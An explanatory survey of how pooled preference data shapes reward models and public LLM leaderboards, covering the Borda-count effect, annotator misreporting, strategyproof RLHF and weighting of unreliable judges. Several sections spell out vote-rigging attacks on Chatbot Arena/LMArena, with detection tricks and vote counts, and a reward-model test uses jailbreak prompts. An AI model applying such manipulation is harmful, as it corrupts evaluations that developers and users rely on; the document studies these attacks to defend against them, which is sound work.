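Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students on low incomes. Suppose 20 percent of users would each gain 10 points from the information, while the other 80 percent would each lose 1 point. Including it would add an average of 1.2 points per user. But annotators with the same views would reject it four times out of five, so a reward model trained on their choices would score including it ln 4 lower than leaving it out.

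Training can then magnify the majority's advantage. If the starting model mentions the grant half the time, the trained model mentions it 20 percent of the time at a β of 1, but only 0.1 percent at a β of 5. Some developers discard the minority's votes even earlier, by keeping only the majority's choice from each set of votes before fitting the reward.

With more than two answers, the fit ranks them by their average win rate, a method called the Borda count. If an answer wins more often than its strength predicts, raising its strength improves the fit, so at the best fit every answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Answers with higher strengths have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by actual win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that reward fitting follows the Borda count when the data pool many people's choices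 without recording who made them. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a strength that can be set independently for each answer.

Suppose three annotators prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to C to A:

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| B | 2 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 70% |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | 20% |

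B gets the highest reward, although three of the five annotators like A best. This can be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But A's supporters can overturn it by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. If one of them does this, B ties with A at 60 percent, and if two do, A comes out ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues point to this known weakness of the Borda count as a reason for annotators to misreport their preferences. Their result concerns what annotators could gain by misreporting, and they don't report observing anyone do so.

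The result also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without C, A would win by three votes to two. Adding a paraphrase of C would raise B's average to 80 percent and leave A's at 60. Because language models produce many near-identical answers, Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-copies as a serious problem for reward models. They describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, and prove that adding another near-copy then barely changes the rewards. The developer still has to decide which answers count as close. Even an apparently technical step, such as keeping only the majority's choice for each pair, can change the winner, because A would then win both its contests.

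### How many votes move a leaderboard?

Public leaderboards of language models use the same fit, and researchers can study their votes more easily than a company's training data. On Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A high rank is good publicity, so a developer could profit from rigging the vote.

An attacker first has to work out which models wrote the answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a collaboration with Chatbot Arena's developers, found that simple software based on word counts could recognise a chosen model with over 95 percent accuracy. It then simulated an attacker who voted for that model whenever the software detected it:

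| Model | Move | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 1st | 1,668 | 110,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

An attacker needed about 65 prompts to cast each vote, because the chosen model seldom appeared, so limiting how often one person can use the site is a useful defence. Chatbot Arena already had such limits and protection against bots, and was adding logins and further checks. At the time, its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the rankings.

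But attackers don't have to wait for their own model to appear in a comparison. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works because every vote affects every model's estimated strength, at least slightly. A vote against a close rival helps the attacker's model even when that model isn't in the comparison, just as A's supporters gained by voting for C over B. In simulations that started from about 1.7 million real votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. Phi-3-small rose 15 places with rigging, compared with one place when the simulation added about 27,000 ordinary votes.

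In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 strategic votes, and the largest gain from up to 10,000 votes was 20 places. Attackers could also enter extra models that lose to their own but beat its rivals. Adding ten copies of the most useful extra model lifted one entry from 19th to 4th, although gains of one to seven places were more typical. Attackers could also write every prompt in a language that the favoured model handles unusually well. Combining the attacks raised a model by up to 45 places.

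These figures come from a small dataset. LMArena's live text leaderboard has over 5 million votes, so an attacker who needed the same 2 percent share there would need over 100,000 votes. A newer leaderboard with few votes would be a much easier target.

Close rankings can be fragile even when nobody is rigging the votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed it. On MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully written prompts, it took 92 of 3,355. Two votes can decide first place only if the top two models are practically tied, and LMArena now shows models as tied when their margins of error overlap. This works well for differences due to chance, but it doesn't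 stop rigging, because false votes shrink the margins of error as much as real ones do. Smoothing doesn't stop it either, since the couple of imaginary votes it adds can't offset thousands of false ones.

### Two populations with the same results

Even if everyone votes honestly, pooled choices can hide what kind of disagreement there is. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), give an example with six models, a to f, and two populations. In the first, 60 percent of people rank the models from a to f and 40 percent rank them in exactly the opposite order. In the second, ten groups of equal size have ten different rankings, but all of them put f fourth. Every pair of models gets the same result in both populations:

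| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to f | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley–Terry ranking | a, b, c, d, e, f | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| Have their favourite in the top three | 60% | 100% |
| Prefer f to b, among those who prefer f to a | 100% | 0% |

The top three models suit everyone in the second population, but in the first they are the three that 40 percent of people like least. No formula that receives only the pooled results can tell these populations apart, however many people vote. Asking the same person about two pairs would distinguish them by revealing the information in the last row, but a dataset with one choice per person, or with no record of who made each choice, can't provide it.

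Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that protects large groups. Ideally, no more than 1/k of users would prefer some model outside the top k to every model in it. The first population's top three break this rule, because 40 percent of people prefer f to all of them. Their method for choosing the top k guarantees a limit of only about 16/k, which is over 100 percent for a top ten and so guarantees nothing. The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to k, and the method assumes that users' answers are consistent. In tests based partly on LMArena data, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the ordinary ranking sometimes broke the 1/k rule.

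A developer whose only data are pooled choices can still lose less than the standard fit does by using Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe. This method doesn't fit a reward. It trains a model whose answers would win at least half of their comparisons against any other model's. Let η measure how reliably people choose the answer they value more. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, every method can fall short of the best average benefit by a factor of about η/2 in the worst case. Nash learning reaches this limit, while the standard fit can fall short by at least about η. But if 60 percent of people prefer one answer to every alternative, Nash learning without a drift penalty always gives that answer, so it offers the other 40 percent no protection.

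### Finding the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that people disagree or were applying different standards. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the choices were about which answer was more helpful and half were about which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which standard applied to each choice.

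The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25 percent of cases. A model that estimated a range of scores for each answer, and used a score near the bottom of that range, did so in 13 percent. It judged helpfulness with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the standard model. These tests covered only the reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with one would behave.

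Scoring by the bottom of the range makes sense when people object that an answer is dangerous, but when they disagree about taste or politics, it gives a small group nearly a veto. The Pell Grant information could lose again, this time because the range includes the students who find it annoying.

### Making honesty the best policy

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that one strategic annotator can do great damage. In a simple case based on the paper's example, one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer X scores 1/2 on each quality, while answer Y scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators are honest, X wins with a total benefit of 1, compared with 3/4 for Y. If the first annotator claims to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, X's apparent total falls to 1/2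 and Y wins. The first annotator's benefit then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second's falls from 1/2 to 0.

MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off person or group by maximising the benefit of whoever gains least, is also open to manipulation. Suppose answer X is worth 6 to one annotator and 5 to another, while Y is worth 8 and 4. The method picks X, because its lower value is 5 and Y's is 4. If the first annotator falsely claims that X is worth only 3 to them, they appear to be the worst off under X, so the method picks Y, which they prefer.

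Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators and no further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten annotators.

The paper's proposal avoids the limit by making stronger assumptions. It estimates how much each annotator cares about each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious estimates of those medians. The idea comes from the theorem that people gain nothing by exaggerating when the median is used. It assumes that a developer can adjust every feature independently, which is plausible for warmth and brevity but not for brevity and thoroughness.

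Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the estimates contain errors. With d features and n comparisons per annotator, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the shortfall from the best result is at most

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The first part shrinks as annotators join, but the second part grows. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The first part also depends on the median being close to the mean in a large group. In a population split 60 to 40 between opposite views, the median would instead match the majority's view.

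*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that are exactly strategyproof. One rule holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which option people prefer, not how strongly. Another, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows their preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie matters only if that person is picked, and then it gives them a worse result. A single model can match the average effect of this lottery, for example by giving short answers 60 percent of the time if 60 percent of people want them.

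Random dictatorship protects minorities in proportion to their size, but it is a poor way to settle safety questions. If 2 percent of people want the model to help with fraud, it would do so 2 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group. They don't prove that this version is strategyproof, and people would have a reason to overstate how badly an answer harms them.

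All these results assume that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features. Kleine Buening and colleagues give proofs but no experiments. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and moral dilemmas. This shows who would gain and lose, but not how people would behave if they knew the rule. Neither team tested its method on a chatbot in public use.

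### Giving unreliable judges less weight

A developer may also want to discount annotators who are careless rather than dishonest. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each judge k a number σₖ:

chance that judge k prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−((a − b)/σₖ))

If A's strength exceeds B's by ln 4, a judge with a σ of 1 prefers A 80 percent of the time, and a judge with a σ of 3 prefers A only 61 percent of the time. The fit estimates the strengths and the σ values together, without known correct answers, and gives less weight to the choices of judges with a high σ.

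Qian and colleagues had language models judge article summaries and replies in conversations by comparing them. Their method matched human ratings better than averaging the judges did. Judges with a high σ also made inconsistent choices more often, for example preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The AI judges in these tests reported their confidence in each choice, so the method may work less well with people who only pick a winner.

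It could also silence a minority. No value of σ in the formula describes someone who reliably prefers the answers that most people reject. The closest fit is a very large σ, which treats that person's choices as coin flips. In the first population above, the 40 percent who rank the models in reverse would lose nearly all their influence, although they never contradict themselves. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes unreliable judges from judges with different preferences, but a low rate of agreement with the majority doesn't show which kind a judge is. Developers could check by repeating some questions and discounting only the people who often contradict their earlier answers. This would reduce the influence of careless annotators but not of consistent dissenters.
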